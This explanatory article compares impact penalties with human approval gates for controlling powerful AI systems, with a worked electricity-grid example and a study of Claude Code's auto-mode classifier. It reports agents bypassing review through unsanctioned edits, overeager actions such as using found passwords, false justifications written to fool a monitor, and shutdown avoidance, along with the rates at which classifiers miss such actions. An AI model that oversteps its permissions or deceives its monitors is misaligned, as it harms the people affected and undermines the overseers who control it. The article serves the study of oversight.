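# Human approval of high-impact AI actions as an alternative to impact penalties

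## What are impact penalties and human authorization?

Impact penalties and human authorization are two methods of keeping an AI system from changing the world more than people want it to. Both depend on impact, which is how much an action changes the world, for good or bad, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Designers subtract an impact penalty from an agent's objective in proportion to the estimated impact of its action, so that the agent gives up some reward to have less impact. Human authorization uses an authorization gate, a rule that stops any action above a set impact threshold until an approver, the person or group entitled to decide, allows it.

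Impact penalties came out of research on side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and so knocks over a vase of water in its path. Its designers could penalize breaking the vase, but they could hardly list everything else a robot might break. The paper therefore considers penalizing change to the environment in general. It argues that unplanned changes are probably bad on average, since they disturb an environment that may already reflect what people want.

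According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the systems that developers build around language models, most agents in production have points where a human operator can inspect a proposed action and approve or reject it.

### The guardian AI

The choice between the two methods matters most for a guardian AI, a powerful AI with a limited mandate to prevent catastrophes and otherwise leave human affairs alone. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined a similar system, a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a massive force of robots. It would hold dangerous technologies in check for up to 200 years while humanity worked out what to build next. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allowed for a version that would prevent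 runaway machine intelligence permanently. Goertzel's Nanny has a wider mandate than a guardian AI because it must also help to abolish disease and scarcity.

Goertzel proposed restraining these powers by giving the Nanny strong inhibitions against modifying its own goals, rapidly modifying its own intelligence, and taking any action whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. The last inhibition comes close to human authorization, but the machine has to predict what people would think instead of asking them. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that these limits make the project much easier. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, they suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems involved in building an AI with fully benevolent goals.

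Preventing a catastrophe can require a very large action, such as disconnecting a country's data centres to stop a hostile program from spreading. A general penalty on large effects discourages such actions the most, which is the main reason to look for an alternative.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes genies from sovereigns, a distinction that helps to classify such a system. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes a genie as carrying out a high-level command and then waiting for another, and a sovereign as acting autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that a genie's orders are limited enough in scope to be completed with a bounded amount of effort, and that the genie can consult its user before and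 during the work.

A guardian AI falls between a genie and a sovereign. Unlike a genie, which waits for orders, it has a standing mandate and must notice threats that nobody has mentioned to it. But the mandate covers only catastrophes and doesn't allow the AI to improve the world as it sees fit. Bostrom considered the line between genies and sovereigns a fine one, and he allowed that either kind might have a preview function that describes what it will do before it does it. An authorization gate requires a human to approve the preview before the AI takes any action above an impact threshold. The guardian can act on its own within its mandate below that threshold, as a sovereign would, but above it must propose an action and wait for the order to proceed, as a genie would.

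### How an impact penalty works

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gave a general form that covers most proposals. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified for the task. The baseline $b_t$ is the state the designer measures impact against, usually the one that would result if the agent did nothing. The function $d$ gives the distance between the actual state and the baseline. The penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much task value the agent gives up to avoid one unit of impact.

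For each option, the agent predicts the resulting state and measures its distance from the state the baseline would have led to. It multiplies that distance by $\lambda$, subtracts the result from the task reward and takes the option with the highest total. A more disruptive option is chosen only when its extra reward exceeds $\lambda$ times its extra distance. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a vase and an omelette. Walking through the vase saves the agent a little time, but with a well-chosen $\lambda$ the penalty outweighs that saving. Breaking eggs is just as irreversible, but the agent can't make an omelette without doing so, and the large reward for making one outweighs the penalty.

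This arrangement needs the task reward. *RLVP* (2026) shows this in a related field, the training of AI agents with penalties for breaking rules. When the experimenters removed the task reward and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every training run, because an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

The most obvious baseline for an impact penalty is the state of the world when the agent started work. This baseline fails wherever the world changes by itself, because the penalty then gives the agent a reason to prevent changes unrelated to its task. Krakovna's group built a toy environment to show this, a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Since eating the dish is irreversible, the agent takes it off the belt.

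A second option is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. This removes the incentive to interfere but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalty. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a grimmer case, in which an AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the world's annual death statistics where they were.

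The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both faults by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes it. This comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase breaks some steps later, when it would break even if the agent did nothing. The remedy is to simulate what happens after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both cases, and compare the results. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that inaction is still sometimes the dangerous choice, since an agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing.

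The distance measure in an impact penalty also has to register the changes that people would call large. Amodei and colleagues considered using empowerment, which is roughly the amount of information that an agent's choices can convey to its future surroundings. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. Empowerment therefore measures how finely the agent can control its surroundings but misses how much the choice matters. Later work focused on what remains possible after an action.

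Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, has this formula in the notation used above:

$$d(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\, R(b_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\big)$$

This penalty averages, over every possible state of the world, how much harder the agent has made that state to reach compared with the baseline. $R(x; y)$ is the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It equals 1 if the world is already in state $y$ and, in the usual version, falls as $y$ takes longer to reach. $N$ is the number of possible states, $b_t$ is again the baseline state, and the maximum with zero discards any gains in reachability. An earlier measure considered only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, so it gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Averaging over all states gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred.

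Attainable utility preservation (AUP) generalizes the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, defined it as follows:

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

The formula penalizes the agent for any change, up or down, in how well it could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing for one step. Each $R_i$ is an auxiliary reward function that represents a goal the agent might have had. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect under that goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Dividing by SCALE, typically the total reward the agent could attain after doing nothing, keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the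 auxiliary rewards.

AUP penalizes gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals, as well as losses, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. An agent that hides in a factory to avoid being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalize it for hiding.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without, for example, wedging a crate into a corner. They generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, which destroyed the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the net reward was $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished the task. The simplest version, which looked only one step ahead, failed the off-switch test because it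 penalized the delayed effect of disabling the switch too little.

A learned impact penalty uses a measure of impact that comes wholly or partly from data or experience instead of a hand-written definition. Amodei and colleagues distinguished defining a measure of impact from learning one. They suggested training it across many tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. AUP is partly learned, since the agent learns the Q-functions from experience while the designer supplies $\lambda$, the baseline and the auxiliary rewards, which may be drawn at random.

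Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, moved two more parts into the learnable column. They replaced the Q-functions with arbitrary scoring functions, which may be smaller language models or simple safety checks, and summed how far each score for an action departs from its score for a cautious baseline action. They also adjusted the weight during operation:

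$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss observed after the latest action, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the average loss that the user will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. Caution rises after a bad outcome and falls after good ones, and under the conditions of the proof, the long-run average loss settles at or below $\alpha$. On a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that the experimenters had made adversarial. The designer still has to choose the baseline action and define what counts as a loss. The correction also comes after the damage, which is easier to accept for a faulty code edit than for a blackout.

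### How an authorization gate works

At a gate, the agent proposes an action before taking it. An impact estimator, which may be the agent itself, a list of rules, a separate model or a person, then estimates how large the action's impact would be. If the estimate is at or below the impact threshold, the action goes ahead. If it is above, the agent submits the proposal to the approver and acts only if the approver allows it.

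Working systems follow this sequence with variations. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how people take part in securing AI agents, reports that the coding tool Cursor and the research system RTBAS ask for approval only when estimated risk passes a threshold. The survey also reports that some products let the approver answer only yes or no, while the developer toolkit LangChain lets the person edit the action before approving it.

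Other gates sort actions by kind instead of using a numerical estimate. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform on which AI agents run scientific computing jobs, an agent may read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. It must ask before submitting a job, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. It must also ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a write could alter the agent's own permissions.

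*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which one set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another allows low-risk actions, and a person decides on the rest. The paper classifies actions by whether they are reversible and by their "impact", meaning the damage an action would do if it were a mistake. Here, "impact" also includes large changes for the better.

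The threshold can also be the boundary of a set of permitted actions that people approve in advance, as *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes. The agent can act freely within the set but must ask before going outside it. The more severe an action is, the more confident the system must be that it belongs in the set.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents in companies, requires human approval for actions such as permanently blocking a bank account or restarting a safety-critical industrial process. If nobody approves or rejects the action in time, the system cancels it or holds it, depending on what the organization has chosen. The architecture separates an agent's ability to initiate an operation from the organization's authority to approve it.

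The two methods differ structurally in who decides whether a high-impact action goes ahead. With an impact penalty, the agent decides by trading impact against reward within its objective. The designer sets their relative weight, or a rule for adjusting it, without having seen the particular case, so a large enough reward can outweigh any finite impact. With human authorization, someone else decides. The agent needs approval however much reward it expects, though the approver may well take that expected reward into account.

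A gate also differs from a flat prohibition because a person can lift it case by case. Krakovna and colleagues preferred penalties to fixed constraints because a rule against irreversible change would forbid breaking eggs for an omelette, however much anyone wanted one. With a gate, a person could approve the omelette. However, a gate does not discourage needless disturbance below its threshold, while a penalty still does.

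Both methods need some estimate of impact, and the same measure can serve either. If no one can specify which large consequences are acceptable, Arbital suggests using the measure to report all large impacts to the operators, in order of size, so that they know which features of a plan to question.

### A grid under attack

An invented example will help compare the methods. An AI defending an electricity grid against sabotage assigns a probability of 0.8 to an attack being under way. It has three possible actions. The figures are illustrative, and the units have no meaning outside the example.

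| Action | Impact | Value if the attack is real | Value if there is no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolate one substation | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Cut off a region | 400 | +900 | −600 |

Watching is the baseline, so its impact is zero by definition. Cutting off the region has an impact of 400 whether or not anyone is attacking, because the same homes and hospitals lose power either way. An attack changes only the value of cutting off the region. The approval threshold is 100, so the AI can watch or isolate the substation without asking, but it must ask for approval before cutting off the region.

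## Why ask a person instead of penalizing impact?

An impact penalty discourages a rescue as much as a disaster of the same size. Designers accept this drawback because a general preference for changing little may be simple enough for an AI to learn with a manageable amount of training.

### Size and worth

Lindner and colleagues illustrated a drawback of impact penalties with a chemical plant. An AI chooses among several reactions that make the same product but leave different waste. It is rewarded for the rate of production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions release oxygen and others release toxic waste, but the penalty per kilogram is the same. The AI may therefore choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases more waste, all of it harmless. Adjusting the penalty weight λ doesn't solve this, because a high weight shuts the plant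 down and a low one leaves the risk of toxic waste. The same penalty would also discourage the AI from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it could do so at no cost.

This matters more for a guardian AI than for a factory controller. It is fair to assume that a living room with a vase in it already reflects what people want, but a guardian takes its largest actions when the world is about to get much worse. If the baseline is what would happen without the AI, preventing a catastrophe is a large departure from it, and the penalty grows with the severity of the catastrophe. The impact of 400 in the grid example counts only the homes and hospitals that the AI disconnects. A measure that also counted the damage averted would give disconnecting them a larger impact during a real attack than during a false alarm.

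The obvious fix is to stop penalizing the effects that people want. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky examined this fix as the problem of allowed consequences. Suppose people ask an AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. If it succeeds, patients notice that they are well, hospitals lose income and the world's population rises. These are all changes from the baseline, but nobody wants the AI to prevent or offset them. The designers might therefore add a rule against penalizing anything that follows from completing the task.

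That rule permits too much. Yudkowsky imagined an AI tasked with painting all cars pink. If it uses ordinary paint, the colour startles owners. If it uses self-replicating pink nanomachines, they may keep replicating and consume bystanders. Both the surprise and the deaths follow from painting the cars. People would accept only the surprise, but a rule that separates the two for that reason encodes a value judgement, and the designers chose to measure impact so that they wouldn't have to write such judgements down.

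Yudkowsky also considered a more neutral test, which allows a consequence if most ways of doing the task would produce it. The test would allow pink paint to surprise the car's owner, because nearly any pink paint would, but it would rule out paint that replicates, because very few kinds do. But the test fails for an AI told to shut down a nuclear plant. People would want the AI to release as little radioactivity as possible, while the test would allow whatever release is typical of a shutdown. Yudkowsky left open whether someone might find a test that needs no values. He also thought that a short list of permitted effects might be enough for a system's normal work.

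A list of acceptable effects suits a cancer cure better than a guardian. The main effects of curing a disease are foreseeable, but a guardian's designers would have to list the acceptable effects of responding to attacks that nobody has yet devised. Attainable utility preservation lets designers choose auxiliary goals that reflect their values. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that the designers must then specify those values well enough to cover every situation, which is the difficulty they started with.

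An authorization gate has a person make the value judgement, one case at a time. A grid operator doesn't need a theory of acceptable blackouts to decide whether to cut off one region tonight. The operator's judgement may still be poor, because they can weigh only the consequences that the proposal describes or that they can work out themselves. But the gate makes one kind of error in the impact measure much less harmful. If the measure wrongly counts good effects as impact, an agent under a penalty may abandon a good action, whereas an agent behind a gate asks an unnecessary question. If the measure misses a large effect, both methods fail.

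A good reason to leave worth out of the measure is that the AI's own idea of worth may be wrong. An AI with mistaken values would regard some harmful changes as improvements, and a penalty that exempted whatever it regarded as an improvement would not apply to them. A gate keeps this protection because the AI must ask a person whenever the estimated change is large enough, even if it thinks the change is good.

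### The agent's own confidence

A penalty also leaves the agent to rely on its own beliefs. In the grid example, the AI must decide how probable an attack has to be before it cuts off a region. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to an attack. The expected value of the cut is $900p - 600(1-p)$, which simplifies to $1500p - 600$, and the penalty on an impact of 400 is $400\lambda$. Isolating one substation is worth 40 whether or not there is an attack, less a penalty of $10\lambda$. The AI prefers the cut when

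$$1500p - 600 - 400\lambda > 40 - 10\lambda$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{640 + 390\lambda}{1500}$$

The AI therefore cuts off the region only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and each unit of λ raises that threshold by 26 percentage points.

| Penalty weight λ | Probability of attack above which the AI cuts off the region | Choice when the AI's estimate is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | Cut off the region |
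| 1 | 69% | Cut off the region |
| 2 | 95% | Isolate one substation |
| 3 | Never | Isolate one substation |

Once λ passes about 2.2, the AI would have to be more than 100% confident of an attack to make the cut, so no evidence can lead it to do so. Above 4, the penalty for even isolating the substation outweighs the benefit, so the AI only watches.

Suppose the AI estimates the probability of an attack at 0.8, but a well-informed observer would put it at 0.3. At 0.3, the cut has an expected value of −150, compared with 40 for isolating the substation. With λ at 1, the AI makes the cut anyway, because 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.69. The penalty is the same whether the AI is right or wrong about the attack, so it doesn't correct the estimate.

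The designers could set λ at 2, which would prevent this mistake. It would also prevent the cut when the estimate of 0.8 is accurate and the cut is worth 600. Avoiding the mistaken cut gains 190, the difference between −150 and 40, while forgoing the justified one loses 560. If the true probability behind an estimate of 0.8 were always either 0.8 or 0.3, the higher weight would do better on average only if it were 0.3 in more than about three quarters of cases, and an AI with estimates that bad shouldn't be defending a grid.

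Finding a suitable weight is also hard in practice. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does what they want. Lindner and colleagues warned that the agent can go straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely as the weight is lowered, and they cited earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that found the useful range can be very small. To put the bar between 80% and 90% in the grid example, the designers would need a λ between about 1.4 and 1.8. Another region would need a different range because the values and the impact would be different. Overman and Bayati's method, which adjusts the weight after each outcome, would move the bar over time but add no information about the attack at hand.

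An approver can add that information. An estimate of 0.8 means that the AI considers an attack four times as likely as a false alarm. Suppose the operator knows that a contractor replaced sensors at the affected substations that morning, and that this is about nine times as likely to have happened if the alarm is false as if the attack is real. The odds of an attack then fall from 4:1 to about 4:9, a probability of roughly 0.3. The operator refuses the cut, and the AI isolates one substation instead. An operator who is no smarter than the AI can therefore improve its decision by knowing something it doesn't.

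Approvers also make mistakes, and how much these matter depends on the true probability of an attack. If the AI isolates the substation whenever the approver refuses the cut, a refusal improves the result by 640 during a false alarm (from −600 to 40) and worsens it by 860 during a real attack (from 900 to 40). If the AI's estimate of 0.8 is accurate, an approver who refuses the cut in every false alarm still does more harm than good by also refusing it in more than about 19% of real attacks. If the true probability is 0.3, even an approver who decides by tossing a coin raises the expected value of the AI's proposal from −150 to −55.

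The benefit of asking therefore depends on how unreliable the agent's estimates are and on whether the approver has evidence of their own. An approver who knows only what the AI has reported, and who agrees with everything, doesn't change the result. One who is cautious by temperament may make it worse. The calculation also assumes that the approver answers before the attack does its damage.

### Someone to hold responsible

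Another argument for approval is that it leaves a person who can answer for the decision. OpenAI took this view in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, its early guidance on AI agents, written by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues in the time of GPT-4. In its example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and instead of buying them locally, the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to let it spend money, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent.

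Shavit and colleagues argued that at least one person, company or other legal body, and never an AI system alone, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that someone has a reason to prevent it. They suggested requiring approval for decisions too important to delegate, such as a large and irreversible financial transaction, and relying more on approval while methods of testing agents remained immature. They left open how to give the user enough context to understand an action and how to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". They also warned that all their recommended practices together would not be enough to deal with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, which are the risks a guardian would be meant to address.

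European law now requires human oversight of some AI systems, but it doesn't require a person to authorize their actions beforehand. The requirement is in Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

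The article does not require a system to wait for permission before a large action, although requiring permission would be one way to provide oversight. Its closest rule covers remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

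The AI in the grid example would probably count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which gives examples to accompany draft guidelines, classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in a grid's data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown. It excludes a system that only warns the control centre of a likely outage as one precaution among several. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission expects the full Act to apply by 2 August 2028.

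Putting a person in charge of the final decision can also make that person a scapegoat. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a 2026 Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, cites researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 argument that the human operator of a complex automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails. The column adds that machines work too fast for people to keep real control and that people tend to trust machines even after warnings. Blaming the person who made the final decision may then be unfair and may leave the system's faults uncorrected.

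In the grid example, the operator might have two minutes to decide, a screen showing an 80% probability of attack, and no other evidence. If the operator approves the cut and there was no attack, the blackout will be recorded as a human decision. But the operator had no practical way to know the estimate was wrong, and would have faced equal blame for refusing if the attack had been real. Shavit and colleagues also noted that people may take the blame for outcomes they could not reasonably have prevented.

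Elish's objection is strongest against a gate whose approver has no real chance to refuse. One answer is to hold the organization responsible for giving the approver enough time, information and authority, since the organization, unlike the operator on shift, can fix those things. But this weakens the original argument, because a court could also hold the organization responsible for an AI that acted under a badly chosen impact penalty, with no approver involved. A gate still has a narrower but useful benefit. It produces a record of a particular decision, including the proposal, the evidence the approver saw and the time available, which investigators can examine after something goes wrong. They would have much less to examine in a penalty weight that the designers chose months earlier.

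### What a penalty does better

An impact penalty works as fast as the AI does and doesn't rely on reviewers, who often tire after many requests. It also affects actions that are too small for anyone to review. Suppose the grid AI could isolate either of two substations with the same benefit of 40, one with an impact of 10 and the other with an impact of 60. Both impacts are below the approval threshold of 100, so a gate gives the AI no reason to prefer the less disruptive option. With λ at only 0.1, the options are worth 39 and 34 after the penalty, so the AI chooses the one that disturbs fewer people every time, without needing anyone's attention.

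*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, October 2026) suggests that even a crude penalty can change how AI agents behave towards people who aren't there to object. The researchers gave pairs of language-model agents separate programming tasks in a shared codebase. Each agent could edit only the files it owned and had to send any other change to a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents often edited their own files to help their partner, which broke no access rule but bypassed the review. The researchers called these edits favours. Some broke services owned by other teams, which had no agent present.

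One test of a penalty used 200 tasks in which the obvious edit would break another team's service but a safe alternative existed. The agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, normally earned 10 points for each test that their own work passed. In the penalty condition, the instructions said both agents would also lose 10 points for each test that failed for the absent teams, and the agents saw a running total of their losses. With the penalty, the share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. Agents also did favours on fewer tasks, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the share of tasks in which the partner that needed help succeeded fell by the same 7 percentage points.

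By those percentages, harmful favours fell by half, from 68 to 34, while harmless ones rose from 87 to 107. Most of the improvement therefore came from agents finding safer ways to help. In one matched pair of runs, the agent without the penalty raised a limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service that used it, while the agent with the penalty created a separate limit for its partner and left the shared one alone. The penalty also caused some needless caution. Without it, one agent safely extended how long its partner's records were kept, but under the penalty it endorsed the same change and didn't make it.

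This penalty applied to harm, not to impact in general. The absent teams' tests defined in advance what counted as damage, so the researchers had already made the value judgement that an impact penalty tries to avoid. They also described the penalty points only in the agents' instructions and did not train the agents on them. The result supports penalizing harms that someone can specify and detect, such as broken software, but an unfamiliar catastrophe is harder to specify and detect.

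Telling agents about the damage worked at least as well as the penalty. In another condition, Choudhury and colleagues told the agents which earlier edit had broken another team's service, without taking points away. Only 20.7% of favours then did harm, and agents did favours on 87% of tasks, more than with no intervention. That amounts to about 36 harmful favours and 138 harmless ones. The agents had been willing to avoid the damage but had mainly lacked knowledge of it. This fits the argument that an approver is useful for the evidence they bring.

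The researchers also tested a reviewer that was always available, using a smaller set of 100 harmful and harmless tasks. Favours disappeared, and the agents that needed changes completed 93% of their tasks, compared with 54% when the reviewer left after a short warm-up. Review made the agents more useful as well as safer, because they could get legitimate changes approved instead of depending on a partner's help. But the reviewer was a script the researchers wrote to approve only harmless changes, so these results show what a gate can achieve when the approver is always present and always right.

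## Who estimates the impact before anyone is asked?

An authorization gate still depends on a measure of impact, because something has to determine which actions are large enough to need approval. If the impact estimator rates an action too low, the approver never hears about it and can't correct the mistake. Suppose the grid AI wrongly predicts that backup lines will keep most of the region supplied, and so rates the regional cut at 90 instead of 400. The approval threshold is 100, so the AI makes the cut without asking, and the operator who knew about the replaced sensors has no chance to mention them.

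### Four estimators

| Estimator | What it can see | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Its own plan and everything it has read | The error behind a bad action also distorts the estimate |
| A fixed list of rules | The kind of action, or the wording of a command | It misses effects that depend on the circumstances |
| A separate model | Whatever the designers show it | It misjudges ambiguous cases, often with confidence |
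| A person | The proposal and the situation outside the system | They work slowly and must look at every action, however harmless |

The agent knows most about what it is trying to do, but an agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy will both propose deleting it and rate the deletion as minor. Training the agent to ask first has limited benefit. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small language models to seek confirmation before any irreversible action. The models learned to associate asking with the names of the tools they had practised with, and asked much less reliably when using unfamiliar ones. Labelling the unfamiliar tools with their effects helped only a little.

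Those labels are a simple list of rules. Kovalenko and Redchych sorted tools into four classes according to whether they only calculate, read data, make correctable changes, or make irreversible changes. Sending an email belongs in the last class because the recipients will have read it. Such a rule classifies a tool the same way every time, and nothing the agent argues can change the label. But it classifies the tool rather than each use, so a £5 payment gets the same label as one that empties the account.

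A separate model can interpret more than a keyword rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared the two on 120 tools that human annotators had labelled. Keyword matching got the labels exactly right for 43.3% of the tools, and a language model that read each tool's description did so for 72.5%. Yan also simulated a user who forbids a whole category of action. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring its least confident answers to the user only reduced the misses to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

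A person may know things that no software does, but if someone has to estimate the impact of every action, the threshold saves no work. People can instead write rules in advance. In a second part of Yan's research, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned task. One group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as the actions came up. The share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided every action separately (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants approved most when asked, and "allow" rules let through only 15.

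### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses rules, a separate model and a person to approve actions. Its auto mode gives most approval decisions to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier therefore both estimates impact and decides on approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

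Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action. The first contains tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions the user has chosen to always allow. Auto mode sets aside user rules known to let arbitrary code run, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from checks. The second tier contains edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later through version control. Actions in these two tiers go ahead without further checks. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, goes to the classifier. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* adds that rules that forbid an action, or require asking the user about it, apply before the classifier runs.

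The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Any action it allows goes ahead. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same information and reasons step by step before deciding.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions: share wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
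| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one the agent takes to help with the user's task but without the user's authority, such as using a password it finds. The second stage cut wrongly blocked ordinary actions from about 850 to about 40, but it also reversed some correct blocks, so about 9 of the 52 overeager actions got through. With so few cases, the true share that gets through could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, and overeager actions that nobody noticed may be harder to catch.

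Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It removes the agent's explanations because an agent could write a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action. It also removes the agent's tool outputs, where an attacker might plant instructions. When Anthropic restored both in a test, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When Anthropic gave it only the actions, the classifier had its lowest miss rate but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

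This restriction suits coding better than it would suit the grid. A coding classifier rarely needs the tool output, since sending passwords to an unknown website is wrong whatever the agent has read. But whether to cut off a region depends on the sensor readings, and the grid AI's account of them is the main evidence but could also mislead the estimator. The estimator would therefore need to get the readings directly from the sensors.

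In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier detects the overwriting but counts the request as permission for it. It can also count approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

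Judging danger and judging permission are different skills. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested them separately by keeping the action the same and changing only the evidence that someone had authorized it. For instance, an assistant may issue a refund while it holds an active delegation but not after someone revokes it. Across 160 test cases, a model built to detect unsafe content allowed all 80 authorized actions but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. The two best models judged every case correctly. However, those cases set out the policy and the evidence in writing, and users seldom say how far their instructions extend.

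Jing and colleagues also found that a block doesn't always reflect a judgement. One small model, asked to give structured reasons with its decision, produced no usable answer in at least 117 of the 160 cases, and the system blocked the action each time. A score that counted only the forbidden actions it stopped would have made the model look like an excellent reviewer.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code usually tells the agent why and has it find a safer approach, without asking the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. The user therefore learns of repeated blocks but isn't asked about an action that the classifier wrongly allows.

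Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands that experimenters substituted for ordinary ones, far more than human reviewers did. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, the classifier missed 12% of them. That fell to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether code was about to go to a public or private repository. Anthropic cautioned against treating the 7% as a rate for real work. It gave no new figure for real overeager actions, so 17% remains the most relevant estimate for those.

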